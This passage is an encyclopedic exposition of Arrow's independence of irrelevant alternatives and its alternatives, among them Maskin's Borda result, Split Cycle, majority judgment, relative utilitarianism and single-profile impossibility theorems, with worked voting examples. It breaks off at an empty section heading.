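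MIIA still excludes many common voting rules. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality rule, which counts only first places, Trump beats Kasich by 40% to 35%. If the middle group moves Rubio to last place, Kasich wins by 60% to 40%. These voters rank Kasich above Trump in both profiles, and never put Rubio between them. MIIA therefore requires that society rank Kasich and Trump the same way in both profiles, so plurality rule violates it.

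### The conditions that single out Borda

Maskin proves that, under certain conditions, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies MIIA. The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, so a profile gives the share of the population with each ranking. It allows any finite number of alternatives. Individual rankings are strict, but the social ranking may contain ties. The rule must also produce a ranking for every part of the population that has a positive share.

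A rule satisfies all seven conditions below if and only if it is the Borda count. Maskin also shows that each condition is necessary, by giving a rule that fails only that condition.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of strict rankings | Pairwise majority, which can produce cycles |
| MIIA | The social ranking of a pair depends only on its order and the number of alternatives between them on each ballot | Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places |
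| Anonymity | Exchanging people's rankings changes nothing | Borda with more weight for some voters |
| Neutrality | The rule treats alternatives alike | Borda with bonus points for one alternative |
| Positive responsiveness | Raising x relative to y on ballots never hurts x against y, and breaks a tie in x's favour if a positive share of voters switch to preferring x | The null rule |
| Ranking consistency | If the population divides into groups with the same strict social ranking, the alternative at its top is also first for the whole population | A rule devised by Gabriel Gendler for three alternatives |
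| Continuity | If society ranks x at least as high as y at profiles arbitrarily close to a given one, it does so there too | Borda with a different result at a few isolated profiles |

Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship do not appear in the list because the other conditions imply them.

Condorcet's cycle shows why these conditions lead to Borda. Suppose the only allowed rankings, from best to worst, are xyz, yzx and zxy, and a third of the population holds each. If society ranked x above y, neutrality and anonymity would also require it to rank y above z and z above x. That would be a cycle, so society must tie all three. Since two-thirds of the population prefer x to y in this tie, positive responsiveness implies that x ranks above y only if more than two-thirds prefer it to y.

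The Borda count has the same threshold. Everyone who prefers x to y ranks them next to each other, and everyone who prefers y to x puts z in between, so each supporter of y counts twice as much as each supporter of x. When people can hold only these three rankings, the order in which someone ranks two alternatives determines how many others are between them, so MIIA is equivalent to IIA. The Borda count is then the only rule that satisfies IIA, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Maskin uses ranking consistency and continuity to extend the result to all profiles.

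### Rules other than Borda

Maskin left open whether the theorem holds for finitely many voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) proves a version for that case. It replaces continuity with a robustness condition, under which the social ranking must not be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

With three candidates, ranking consistency is essential. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules other than Borda's that satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and weak Pareto, both for infinite electorates and for large enough finite ones.

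Maskin gives a formula for one of them, which amounts to a Borda count with adjustable weights. The six strict rankings of three alternatives form two families, each a cycle of three rankings. The rule multiplies each ballot's points by 6 plus the share of voters whose rankings are in the same family. Suppose 200 people vote as follows.

| Voters | Ranking | Family | Clinic's lead over the library, per ballot |
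|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | clinic, park, library | A | 2 |
| 40 | library, clinic, park | A | −1 |
| 13 | clinic, library, park | B | 1 |
| 67 | library, park, clinic | B | −2 |

The clinic leads the library by 120 points in family A and trails it by 121 in family B, so the library wins the ordinary Borda count by one point. But family A contains 60% of the voters, so its ballots have a weight of 6.6, and those in family B have 6.4. The clinic's weighted lead is 120 × 6.6 − 121 × 6.4 = 17.6, so the clinic ranks above the library in the weighted count.

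This rule satisfies MIIA because, with three alternatives, the order of a pair and the number of alternatives between them determine a ballot's family. It can fail ranking consistency because combining two groups of voters changes the size of each family and therefore the weights.

Gendler (2024) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that no such alternatives exist with four or more candidates. If the number of voters is finite, the only rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, its reverse and the null rule. These parallel the three possibilities in Wilson's theorem, with the Borda count in place of a dictator. Adding weak Pareto leaves only the Borda count, so neither ranking consistency nor a substitute for continuity is necessary. The same conditions, including weak Pareto, also leave only the Borda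 count when the electorate is infinite.

A profile with a fourth project illustrates the method of proof.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | pool | park | library |
| Ben | park | pool | library | clinic |
| Cara | library | pool | clinic | park |

Ana ranks the clinic three places above the library, while Ben and Cara rank the library one and two places above the clinic. The comparisons of the library with the park and of the park with the clinic follow the same pattern, with different voters in each role. By MIIA, anonymity and neutrality, all three comparisons must have the same result. A strict preference in that result would create a cycle, so the clinic, the library and the park must tie. One voter's three-place preference therefore balances a one-place and a two-place preference in the other direction, as it does under Borda's rule.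 This argument does not work with only three alternatives, because they can be at most two places apart.

### The objection from cycles

Holliday and Pacuit think MIIA repeats a mistake in IIA. They argue that whether x should rank above y can depend on whether voters' other preferences form a cycle. The two profiles below illustrate this.

| Voter | Profile with a cycle | Profile without a cycle |
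|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic, library, park, pool | clinic, library, park, pool |
| Ben | library, park, pool, clinic | library, park, pool, clinic |
| Cara | park, pool, clinic, library | clinic, library, park, pool |
| Dan | pool, clinic, library, park | clinic, library, park, pool |

In the first profile, the symmetry among voters and projects means that society cannot rank any project strictly above the next in the cycle. Each voter ranks the clinic and the library in the same order in both profiles, with the same number of projects between them. MIIA therefore requires the clinic and the library to tie in the second profile too, although three of the four voters rank the clinic first. The Borda count also ties the two projects, with 9 points each.

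Someone who accepts Maskin's argument about intensity can reasonably hold that Ben's strong preference for the library balances three weak preferences for the clinic. Holliday and Pacuit would let the clinic win, because it beats every other project by three votes to one. They also note that a voter may place candidates between two others for strategic reasons, in which case the gap between those two does not measure intensity.

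They also disagree with Maskin about spoilers. Suppose three voters rank the projects clinic, library, park, and two rank them library, park, clinic. The library wins the Borda count with 7 points to the clinic's 6. Without the park, the clinic would beat the library by three votes to two. The clinic loses only because the park is an option, even though the park comes last and loses to the clinic head to head.

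Maskin uses a narrower definition of a spoiler when he claims that MIIA prevents them. He treats an absent candidate as one whom everyone ranks last, and a spoiler as one who changes the result when some voters move that candidate from last place to first. This move never puts the spoiler between the other two candidates, so under MIIA it can't change their order. But in the park example, two voters rank the spoiler between the other projects, and MIIA allows that to affect the result.

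### Coherent IIA

Holliday and Pacuit propose Coherent IIA, which lets society withdraw a defeat only when conflict elsewhere increases. Suppose x defeats y in one election, and every voter ranks x against y the same way in a second. Suppose also that the two elections have the same majority margins, except that in the second some of the other candidates may be missing and some margins between other pairs may be smaller or absent. Coherent IIA then requires x to defeat y in the second election too.

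Their preferred rule, Split Cycle, satisfies this condition. It starts with the pairwise majority wins and, in each cycle, discards the win with the smallest margin, or all such wins if several share that margin. The remaining wins count as defeats. Suppose seven people vote as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | clinic, library, park |
| 2 | library, park, clinic |
| 2 | park, clinic, library |

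The clinic beats the library by 5 to 2, the library beats the park by 5 to 2, and the park beats the clinic by 4 to 3. Split Cycle discards the park's narrow win, so the clinic is the only undefeated project. The clinic defeats the library and the library defeats the park, but the clinic does not defeat the park. The social relation is therefore acyclic but not transitive.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle keeps the most defeats of any rule that satisfies Coherent IIA and five more familiar conditions. One of these is that adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing. If a candidate beats every other by a majority, no cycle includes that candidate, so Split Cycle elects them outright. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* reports that only two of more than 300 ranked elections in the United States are known to have lacked such a candidate.

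### Advantages and standards

Holliday and Kelley give a general model of rules that respond to conflict in this way. Each pair has an advantage and a standard. The advantage of x over y depends only on how voters rank those two, and the advantage of y over x is its negative. The standard depends on the rest of the profile and is never below zero. Society ranks x above y exactly when x's advantage exceeds the standard.

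Every rule that satisfies IIA fits this model with a standard that is always zero. If the standard varies, conflict elsewhere can cancel x's advantage over y, but it can never make society prefer y. The model therefore implies Baigent's condition against reversals.

The model also implies orderability, a condition requiring that if a change in how people rank x against y helps x in one context, it cannot hurt x in another. Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits the model exactly when it satisfies both conditions. The Borda count fails because it allows reversals. Charles Dodgson proposed a rule that scores each candidate by how many swaps of neighbouring candidates that candidate would need to beat all the others. This rule violates orderability. In an example with 43 voters, the same changes to voters' rankings of x and z put z ahead in one context and x ahead in another.

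One rule that fits the model uses the covering relation. It ranks x above y if a majority prefers x to y and every alternative that beats x also beats y. The advantage is x's majority margin over y. The standard is zero if every alternative that beats x also beats y, and otherwise equals the number of voters, which no margin can exceed.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
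| Ana | clinic | library | park | pool |
| Ben | library | park | pool | clinic |
| Cara | park | pool | clinic | library |

Everyone prefers the park to the pool. Only the library beats the park, and it also beats the pool, so the covering rule ranks the park above the pool. The rule leaves the other five pairs unranked. It thus satisfies weak Pareto without creating a cycle or giving anyone a veto. Its social preferences are transitive but incomplete.

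Incompleteness alone does not avoid the impossibility. Holliday and Kelley show that, with at least four alternatives, Baigent's condition and weak Pareto still imply that someone has a veto if strict social preference is negatively transitive, meaning that if x is not above y and y is not above z, then x is not above z. The covering rule violates negative transitivity in the example, since the park is not above the clinic and the clinic is not above the pool, but the park is above the pool.

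Arrow defended completeness by arguing that society must always choose something, because "some social state will prevail". Holliday and Kelley reply that society can choose any alternative as long as it ranks no other above it, even if it cannot compare every pair. In the example, the clinic, the library and the park all qualify, so the rule needs a tiebreaker.

### Information about fairness

IIA can also exclude information about whether an allocation is fair. Suppose Ana and Ben share ten apples and ten pears, and each always wants more of both.

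| Allocation | Ana receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|
| S | 8 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 8 pears |
| T | 9 apples, 4 pears | 1 apple, 6 pears |

Ana prefers T and Ben prefers S, whatever their tastes. If Ana mostly likes apples, she prefers her own share at S to Ben's, which is a reason to regard S as fair. If she mostly likes pears, she prefers Ben's share, which may be a reason to move to T. But swapping their shares would produce a third allocation, and under IIA society cannot use Ana's opinion of that allocation when comparing S with T.

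The economist Marc Fleurbaey's weak independence allows this kind of information. It lets the social ranking of two allocations depend on each person's indifference curves through their shares in those allocations. An indifference curve shows the combinations of goods that a person finds equally good. Ana's curve through her share at S shows whether she would prefer Ben's share. Unlike MIIA, this condition does not depend on the number of alternatives, so adding possible allocations would not change the information used.

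### Whether to accept independence

In 1963 Arrow defended IIA by arguing that society can in principle observe preferences among the available alternatives, but not among infeasible ones. Bengt Hansson replied that this supports only part of the condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow's choice version of IIA applies to every possible feasible set, while the argument from observation concerns only the set actually available. When three candidates are available, voters' preferences about all three may be observable, yet IIA prevents society from using preferences about the third to compare the other two.

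Mackie makes a related point about the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 contest between Gore and Bush, it was reasonable to ignore whether voters preferred Abraham Lincoln to George Washington, because neither was running. But Nader was running, so observability gives no reason to exclude preferences about him. Maskin goes further and argues for using these preferences because they may show how strongly voters prefer Gore or Bush over the other.

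The political scientist Iain McLean defends IIA on different grounds: "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability". In this section's first example, if Ana's original ranking is sincere, she can manipulate the result by falsely ranking the library last, which puts the clinic ahead of it. Proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns strategic voting, link such manipulation to violations of IIA. Maskin notes that with three alternatives, the Borda count is immune to it essentially only when voters' rankings all come from one Condorcet cycle.

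But manipulability does not justify IIA on its own. Because of Arrow's theorem, a society that keeps IIA to discourage strategic voting must give up something else, such as a complete ranking.

The political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn offer another defence of IIA, which Holliday and Pacuit discuss. Patty and Penn's condition, unilateral flip independence, requires that when one voter swaps two neighbouring candidates in their ranking, only the social comparison between those two can change. They prove that this condition is equivalent to IIA. For strict rankings, this is because a series of such swaps can connect any two profiles that agree on x and y without ever swapping x with y. Under the condition, none of these swaps can change the social ranking of x and y, so it must be the same in both profiles.

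Holliday and Pacuit reply that even one swap can change the context in an important way. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to both of the others, so society can reasonably rank a above b. If the second voter swaps a and c, the result is Condorcet's cycle, and treating all voters equally and all candidates equally then rules out ranking a above b. The second voter still ranks b above a, but the swap has removed the consistent majority ranking that supported ranking a above b.

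Patty and Penn (2019) defend IIA for decisions that combine several criteria, where each ranking represents how the options perform on one criterion. They do not find it compelling for elections.

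## Independence when people report utilities or grades

The Borda count uses third alternatives to infer how strongly people feel, but a rule could instead let people report more than a ranking. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that each person has a utility function, which gives every alternative a number. A rule turns a profile of these functions into a social ordering. In this framework, IIA requires that if no one's utility for x or for y differs between two profiles, society ranks x and y the same way in both.

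### Adding utilities

Suppose Ana and Ben have these utilities, and society ranks the projects by their total.

| Person | Clinic | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The park has no effect on how the clinic compares with the library. If both people raised their utility for the park to 10, it would move into first place, but the clinic would still lead the library by 7 to 6. Adding utilities therefore satisfies IIA. It also satisfies weak Pareto, always produces an ordering and has no dictator.

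But if we double Ben's numbers to 2, 8 and 6, the library leads the clinic by 10 to 8. Whether this is a problem depends on what the numbers mean. Economists often derive them from preferences over lotteries, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the table, Ben is indifferent between the park and a lottery that gives him the library with probability 2/3 and the clinic with probability 1/3, because 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3. The doubled numbers imply the same indifference. Multiplying Ben's utilities by any positive number, or adding a constant to them all, changes none of his preferences over lotteries. Utilities with this property are called cardinal. We cannot tell from Ben's choices which of these scales should be added to Ana's.

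### Sen's impossibility without comparability

Cardinal non-comparability requires the social ordering to stay the same when each person's utilities are rescaled separately. Sen showed that any rule satisfying this condition along with IIA, weak Pareto and unrestricted domain has a dictator, as in Arrow's theorem.

*Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2004) gives a short proof that such a rule can use only people's rankings. The proof starts with two profiles in which each person's ranking of the clinic and the library is the same, although the utilities differ. Ben's utilities might be as follows.

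| Profile | Clinic | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| First, rescaled | 0 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Second | 0 | 100 | −50 |

Multiplying Ben's first utilities by 100/3 and subtracting 100/3 gives the middle row, which matches the second profile on the clinic and the library. We can do the same for everyone else, using different constants. Cardinal non-comparability implies that the social ordering is the same at the first profile and the rescaled one. IIA implies that society ranks the clinic against the library the same way at the rescaled profile and the second one. The social ranking of the pair therefore depends only on how each person ranks the two, and Arrow's theorem applies. Bordes and colleagues use the same step to extend Wilson's theorem to cardinal utilities.

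Cardinal utilities contain more information than rankings. They show, for example, that Ben's preference for the library over the clinic is three times as strong as his preference for it over the park. But comparing two such gaps requires at least three alternatives, and IIA allows the rule to use only two. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens with a quotation that makes a similar point: if comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences, those comparisons must draw on other alternatives, so IIA "must be violated".

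In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) object that Sen's framework does not distinguish a change in well-being from a change in the scale used to measure it. Doubling Ben's numbers could mean that he now benefits twice as much from every project, which might be a good reason to change the social ranking, or it could mean only that the scale has changed. Under cardinal non-comparability, the ranking must stay the same in either case. They propose a more general framework that explicitly accounts for the scales.

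### What comparisons between people allow

If utilities can be compared between people, the rule need only be unaffected by changes of scale that preserve those comparisons. One possibility is the utilitarian rule, which adds utilities. Another, based on John Rawls's difference principle, ranks alternatives by the worst-off person's utility. In the first table, the lowest utility is 2 for the library, 1 for the clinic and 0 for the park, so this rule ranks them in that order.

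Both rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions in their restated form, but they require different comparisons.

| Change to the numbers | Utilitarian ranking | Worst-off-first ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Each person multiplies by their own positive number | Can change | Can change |
| Each person adds their own constant | Stays the same | Can change |
| Everyone multiplies by the same positive number | Stays the same | Stays the same |
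| Everyone applies the same increasing function | Can change | Stays the same |

The utilitarian rule requires a common unit for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, but we can apply the worst-off-first rule knowing only whose utility is lower.

IIA still restricts the rule considerably. Pareto indifference requires society to tie two alternatives if each person has the same utility for both. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that, with an unrestricted domain, IIA and Pareto indifference together imply that the social ranking depends only on the utilities, not on what the alternatives are.

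For example, suppose that at one profile Ana and Ben have utilities of 6 and 1 for the clinic and 2 and 4 for the library, and society ranks the clinic above the library. At a second profile, they have utilities of 6 and 1 for the park and 2 and 4 for a pool. We can construct a third profile in which the clinic and the park both have utilities of 6 and 1, while the library and the pool both have 2 and 4. By IIA, society ranks the clinic above the library at the third profile too. Pareto indifference ties the park with the clinic and the pool with the library, so the park is above the pool. By IIA, the park is also above the pool at the second profile.

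In the earlier example of Peter and Paul, IIA alone allowed society to approve a transfer from rich to poor and reject one from poor to rich. If we add Pareto indifference, society must treat the two transfers alike when the utilities involved are the same.

### Median grading

People can also grade alternatives, for example as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, points out that such grades can be compared but not meaningfully added or averaged. IIA for grades requires the social ranking of x and y to depend only on the grades people give those two.

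With an odd number of people, median grading ranks each alternative by the middle one of its grades.

| Voter | Clinic | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | excellent | good | poor |
| Ben | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Cara | acceptable | poor | good |
| Median | acceptable | good | poor |

The voters' rankings form Condorcet's cycle, but by median grade the library comes first, the clinic second and the park third. Ana and Cara both grade the clinic above the library, so a majority vote between those two would choose the clinic instead.

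According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's restated conditions. IIA holds because an alternative's median depends only on its own grades. The ranking cannot contain a cycle because the grades have a fixed order. If everyone gives x a higher grade than y, x also has the higher median. Nobody is a dictator. For example, if Ana grades the clinic excellent and the library good, while Ben and Cara do the reverse, the library ranks higher despite Ana's grades.

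Balinski and Laraki's *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007) develops this idea into a method called majority judgment. With an even number of voters, it uses the lower of the two middle grades. If two alternatives have the same middle grade, it removes one copy of that grade from each and compares the middle grades again, repeating this as necessary. Two alternatives can tie only if they have identical sets of grades. With just two grades, "approve" and "disapprove", majority judgment gives the same ranking as approval voting.

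Balinski and Laraki say their theory "avoids all impossibilities". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an escape from Arrow's theorem within an ordinal framework, since the method uses the order of the grades but not the distances between them. Balinski and Laraki reject the label "ordinal" because they think a grade in a common language has an absolute meaning. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover voters who sort candidates into classes such as "good" and "very good".

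### When the same grade means different things

Suppose Ana becomes a stricter grader and now calls the clinic good, the library poor and the park terrible. She thinks no worse of any project and still ranks them in the same order. But the library's median grade falls from good to poor, while the clinic's stays at acceptable, so the clinic moves into first place. Stricter grading has the same kind of effect as rescaling one person's utilities.

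Balinski and Laraki recognise that judges need a common language. They prove that no method satisfying their basic conditions gives consistent results if each judge's grades can be stretched separately. They identify this result with Arrow's impossibility. If everyone's grades are stretched in the same way, the only methods that satisfy the conditions and give consistent results always pick the grade at a fixed rank, such as the highest, the middle or the lowest.

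Morreau argues in *Grading in Groups* that using the same words is not enough, because people may have different thresholds for the same grade. In his example, Mr. Easy and Ms. Measly each grade one test that both candidates for a job took. Mr. Easy gives a B for scores as low as 60%, while Ms. Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for scores up to 65%.

| Candidate | Easy's test | Measly's test | Average score |
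|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, B | 88%, B | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89%, B | 64%, D | 76.5% |

Jack has the better grades, but Jill has the higher average score. An employer who sees only the grades cannot detect this.

Morreau calls a grading rule sound if its rankings always agree with a direct combination of the graders' underlying opinions, whichever opinions are compatible with their grades. He proves that no rule is sound under the following conditions:

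- There are at least three items, which the graders may rank in any way.
- The rule produces a complete ranking, satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator.
- The method of combining the underlying opinions satisfies IIA.
- Each grader's thresholds could be anywhere, independently of the others'.

If the thresholds could be anywhere, a grader's opinions are compatible with any set of grades that puts the items in the same order, so the grades give information only about rankings. A sound rule would then have to give the same result for all grade profiles with the same rankings, which would make it a social welfare function of the kind Arrow's theorem rules out.

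Median grading still satisfies the restated conditions, whatever the grades mean, but Morreau's theorem adds the requirement that the result reflect what the graders think. Expert panels can come closer to meeting this requirement by discussing examples and agreeing on standards. Balinski and Laraki tested their method at a wine competition in 2006, where trained judges described each wine as excellent, very good, good, average or mediocre. Morreau doubts that millions of voters could agree on thresholds in this way, and officials cannot adjust a ballot to correct for a voter's generous grading. But he allows that in a large electorate, strict and lenient voters might cancel each other out.

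### Normalising utilities

Another way to compare people is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst alternative gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then adds them up. Doubling Ben's original numbers no longer affects the result, because the rescaling cancels it out.

| Person | Clinic | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
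| Ana | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The library now ranks above the clinic. But suppose Ben comes to like the park much more, so that his original utilities are 1 for the clinic, 4 for the library and 13 for the park. The park becomes his best alternative, and his normalised utility for the library falls from 1 to 1/4. The library's total falls to 7/12, below the clinic's 1. Neither person's original utility for the clinic or the library has changed, so the reversal violates IIA.

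*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example where this sensitivity seems reasonable. One person has utilities of 1, 0 and α for three options, and another has 0, 1 and α. IIA requires the same social ranking for every α between 0 and 1, because neither person's ranking changes. Yet the third option looks like a good compromise if α is close to 1 and a bad one if α is close to 0. Relative utilitarianism ranks it first when α is above 1/2 and last when below.

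### Independence of redundant alternatives

Dhillon and Mertens showed that when people have preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies certain weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They explain that their main change is to drop IIA's requirement that social preferences ignore differences in intensity.

Dhillon and Mertens's "Relative Utilitarianism" replaces IIA with independence of redundant alternatives. An alternative outside a set is redundant if there is a lottery over the set that everyone finds exactly as good. If each person's preferences over the set are the same in two profiles, and every alternative outside it is redundant in both, then society's preferences over the set must also be the same in both.

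For example, suppose Ana and Ben both consider a pool as good as an even chance of the clinic or the library, which makes the pool redundant. If they later consider it as good as an even chance of the library or the park, the condition requires the social ranking of the other three projects to stay the same. Normalisation satisfies this condition because a redundant alternative never extends anyone's range. The condition does not apply when Ben changes his mind about the park, because the park is not redundant. Ana ranks it below the clinic and the library, so no lottery over those two is as bad for her.

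Brandl extends this result to people who disagree about probabilities. His rule ranks acts, whose outcomes may depend on the state of the world, by averaging people's beliefs and adding their normalised utilities. Independence of redundant acts applies to a set of acts if, for every other act, the set contains one that everyone finds equally good. If two profiles agree on such a set, society must rank its members the same way in both.

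Brandl proves that his rule follows from this condition and five others, given at least three people and four outcomes, except where everyone has the same or exactly opposite utilities:

- Restricted monotonicity: suppose society is indifferent between two acts while one person is indifferent among all acts. If that person comes to prefer one of the two, society must prefer it too, provided that the person's new beliefs and society's old ones give each act the same probabilities of outcomes.
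- Faithfulness: if everyone is indifferent among all acts, so is society.
- No belief imposition: no individual can make society adopt their beliefs.
- Continuity: small changes in individual preferences cause only small changes in social preferences.
- Anonymity: the rule treats people alike.

Without independence of redundant acts, a rule could satisfy the other five conditions and still give people more weight the closer their preferences are to some fixed standard. Independence prevents a person's weight from depending on their preferences.

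### Weakening independence or menu independence

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) separate two restrictions in Arrow's framework. The first is the choice version of IIA, under which the social ranking of the alternatives on a menu cannot depend on preferences about alternatives outside it. The second, menu independence, requires that removing alternatives from the menu not change the social ranking of the rest.

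Besides IIA and menu independence, the theorem requires that social preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that the rule satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity. No rule meets all five conditions, but weakening either IIA or menu independence leaves exactly one rule.

Both weaker conditions use comparable alternatives. An alternative is comparable to a set if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the set. The lottery may differ from person to person, whereas a redundant alternative requires one lottery that works for everyone. The utility of a comparable alternative lies within each person's existing range, so adding it does not affect normalisation.

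| New condition | What it requires | Condition kept | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu independence of comparable alternatives | Removing alternatives from the menu does not affect the ranking of the rest if each is comparable to the alternatives that remain | IIA | Add utilities normalised over the menu |
| Independence of irrelevant comparable alternatives | Changing preferences about alternatives outside the menu does not affect its ranking if each of them is comparable to all the unaffected alternatives, both before and after | Menu independence | Add utilities normalised over all possible alternatives |

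The second rule is the same as Dhillon and Mertens'. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the conditions. Every redundant alternative is comparable, so independence of redundant alternatives is weaker than Peitler and Schlag's condition. They show that the weaker condition would not be enough for their second theorem.

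The two rules can disagree sharply. If a menu has only two alternatives, normalising over the menu gives each person's favourite 1 and the other 0, so the first rule is majority voting. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example from Pearce in which the majority's choice seems wrong. Under x, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four each get 1,000 toys and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, so the first rule chooses it.

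If the scale also covers possible alternatives in which one of the first four children dies instead, each of those children might value 1,001 toys at 1 and 1,000 toys at 0.999, while the fifth values x at 0 and y at 0.99. The total is 4 for x and 4.986 for y, so the second rule chooses y, even though the added alternatives are not on the menu.

Peitler and Schlag also apply the second rule to a monopolist who can charge students and adults different prices. Each group's score is based on its consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value a product above what they pay for it. The normalised score is 0 if the price is so high that nobody in the group buys, and 1 if the price equals the production cost, which is zero in this example.

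| Policy | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Students' score | Adults' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students pay $20, adults $35 | $10,000 | $61,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everyone pays $30 | $2,500 | $80,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Total consumer surplus is higher with a single price, at $82,500 against $71,250. But if the groups are the same size, separate prices score higher after normalisation, because under a single price students lose a larger share of their possible benefit than adults gain. If students make up less than about 29% of buyers, the single price scores higher.

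The second rule's results depend on which alternatives count as possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related theory by Yves Sprumont for not specifying the set of relevant outcomes, because a planner could choose that set to justify almost any decision. Their own rule is open to a similar objection unless the setting determines what is possible, as the range of prices does in this example.

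## Impossibility theorems that do not assume independence

Some theorems reach conclusions like Arrow's without assuming IIA. They assume neutrality, individual rights or immunity to strategic voting instead.

### Samuelson's objection

Before Arrow, the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson developed a different kind of social welfare function. It takes people's preferences as given and assigns higher numbers to allocations of goods that are better for society. In *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) reconstruct the long dispute over whether Arrow's theorem applies to such functions.

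Samuelson argued in 1967 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to Bergson's social welfare function. Arrow's rule must handle every profile of individual preferences, but Bergson's function needs only one: "It could be any one, but it is only one." IIA restricts how social rankings may differ between profiles, so it has no effect when there is only one profile.

Sen and Arrow both replied that if any profile could be the actual one, the function must work for all of them. Samuelson's actual objection was to requiring any link between the results at different profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Little's similar objection fits within Arrow's framework, since anyone who accepts it can drop conditions such as IIA.

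### Neutrality within one profile

Other theorists tried to answer Samuelson using only a single profile of preferences. Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved that a dictator can emerge even in this setting. Robert Pollak gave a clearer version of the result in 1979.

These theorems replace IIA with neutrality within a single profile. If each person ranks x against y the same way as z against w, society must do the same. Together with a social ordering, weak Pareto and a sufficiently varied profile, this condition implies that there is a person whose every strict preference society shares.

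*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem: Two Simple Single-Profile Versions* (Feldman and Serrano 2008) gives a short proof for two people, using strong Pareto. The proof needs only three alternatives arranged in a particular way.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | park |
| Ben | park | clinic | library |

Ana ranks the clinic first, the library second and the park last, while Ben ranks the park first, the clinic second and the library last. Both prefer the clinic to the library, so society does too. Ana and Ben disagree in the same way about the clinic and the park as about the library and the park, so by neutrality society must treat the two comparisons alike. If it tied the park with both of the others, transitivity would make the clinic and the library tie, which contradicts society's preference for the clinic. Society therefore sides with the same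 person on both comparisons, and by neutrality it does so wherever the two disagree. When only one of them is indifferent between two options, strong Pareto makes society follow the other's preference. The person society sides with is therefore a dictator.

Arrow's proof uses IIA to extend a result about one pair of alternatives from one profile to another. The proofs here keep the profile fixed and use neutrality to extend a result to other pairs. The fixed profile must therefore already contain the patterns of disagreement that Arrow could construct at will.

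With three people, the variety in Ana and Ben's profile is no longer enough to produce an impossibility. Feldman and Serrano give an example in which majority rule works.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | park | pool |
| Ben | park | clinic | library | pool |
| Cara | clinic | park | pool | library |

The majority ranking is clinic, park, library, pool, which matches nobody's own ranking. But if Cara swaps the clinic and the library, the majority preferences among the clinic, the library and the park form a cycle.

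Pollak avoided such exceptions by requiring every possible pattern of preferences over three alternatives to occur somewhere in the profile. Parks's similar condition needs at least 3ⁿ alternatives for n people, which is 27 for three people and 59,049 for ten. Feldman and Serrano require much less. For each decisive group with two or more members, there must be three alternatives that people rank as in the group contraction lemma. They also strengthen neutrality so that extra support never harms an alternative. Under this stronger condition, a group that prevails on one pair against everyone else is decisive over every pair, and the contraction argument reduces the decisive group to a single person.

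A dictator in one profile can be harmless. For example, if three members of a five-person committee have identical preferences and the committee uses majority rule, each of the three counts as a dictator. Feldman and Serrano reply that their variety conditions exclude this case, and that in other societies a dictator would override real opposition.

### Samuelson's chocolates

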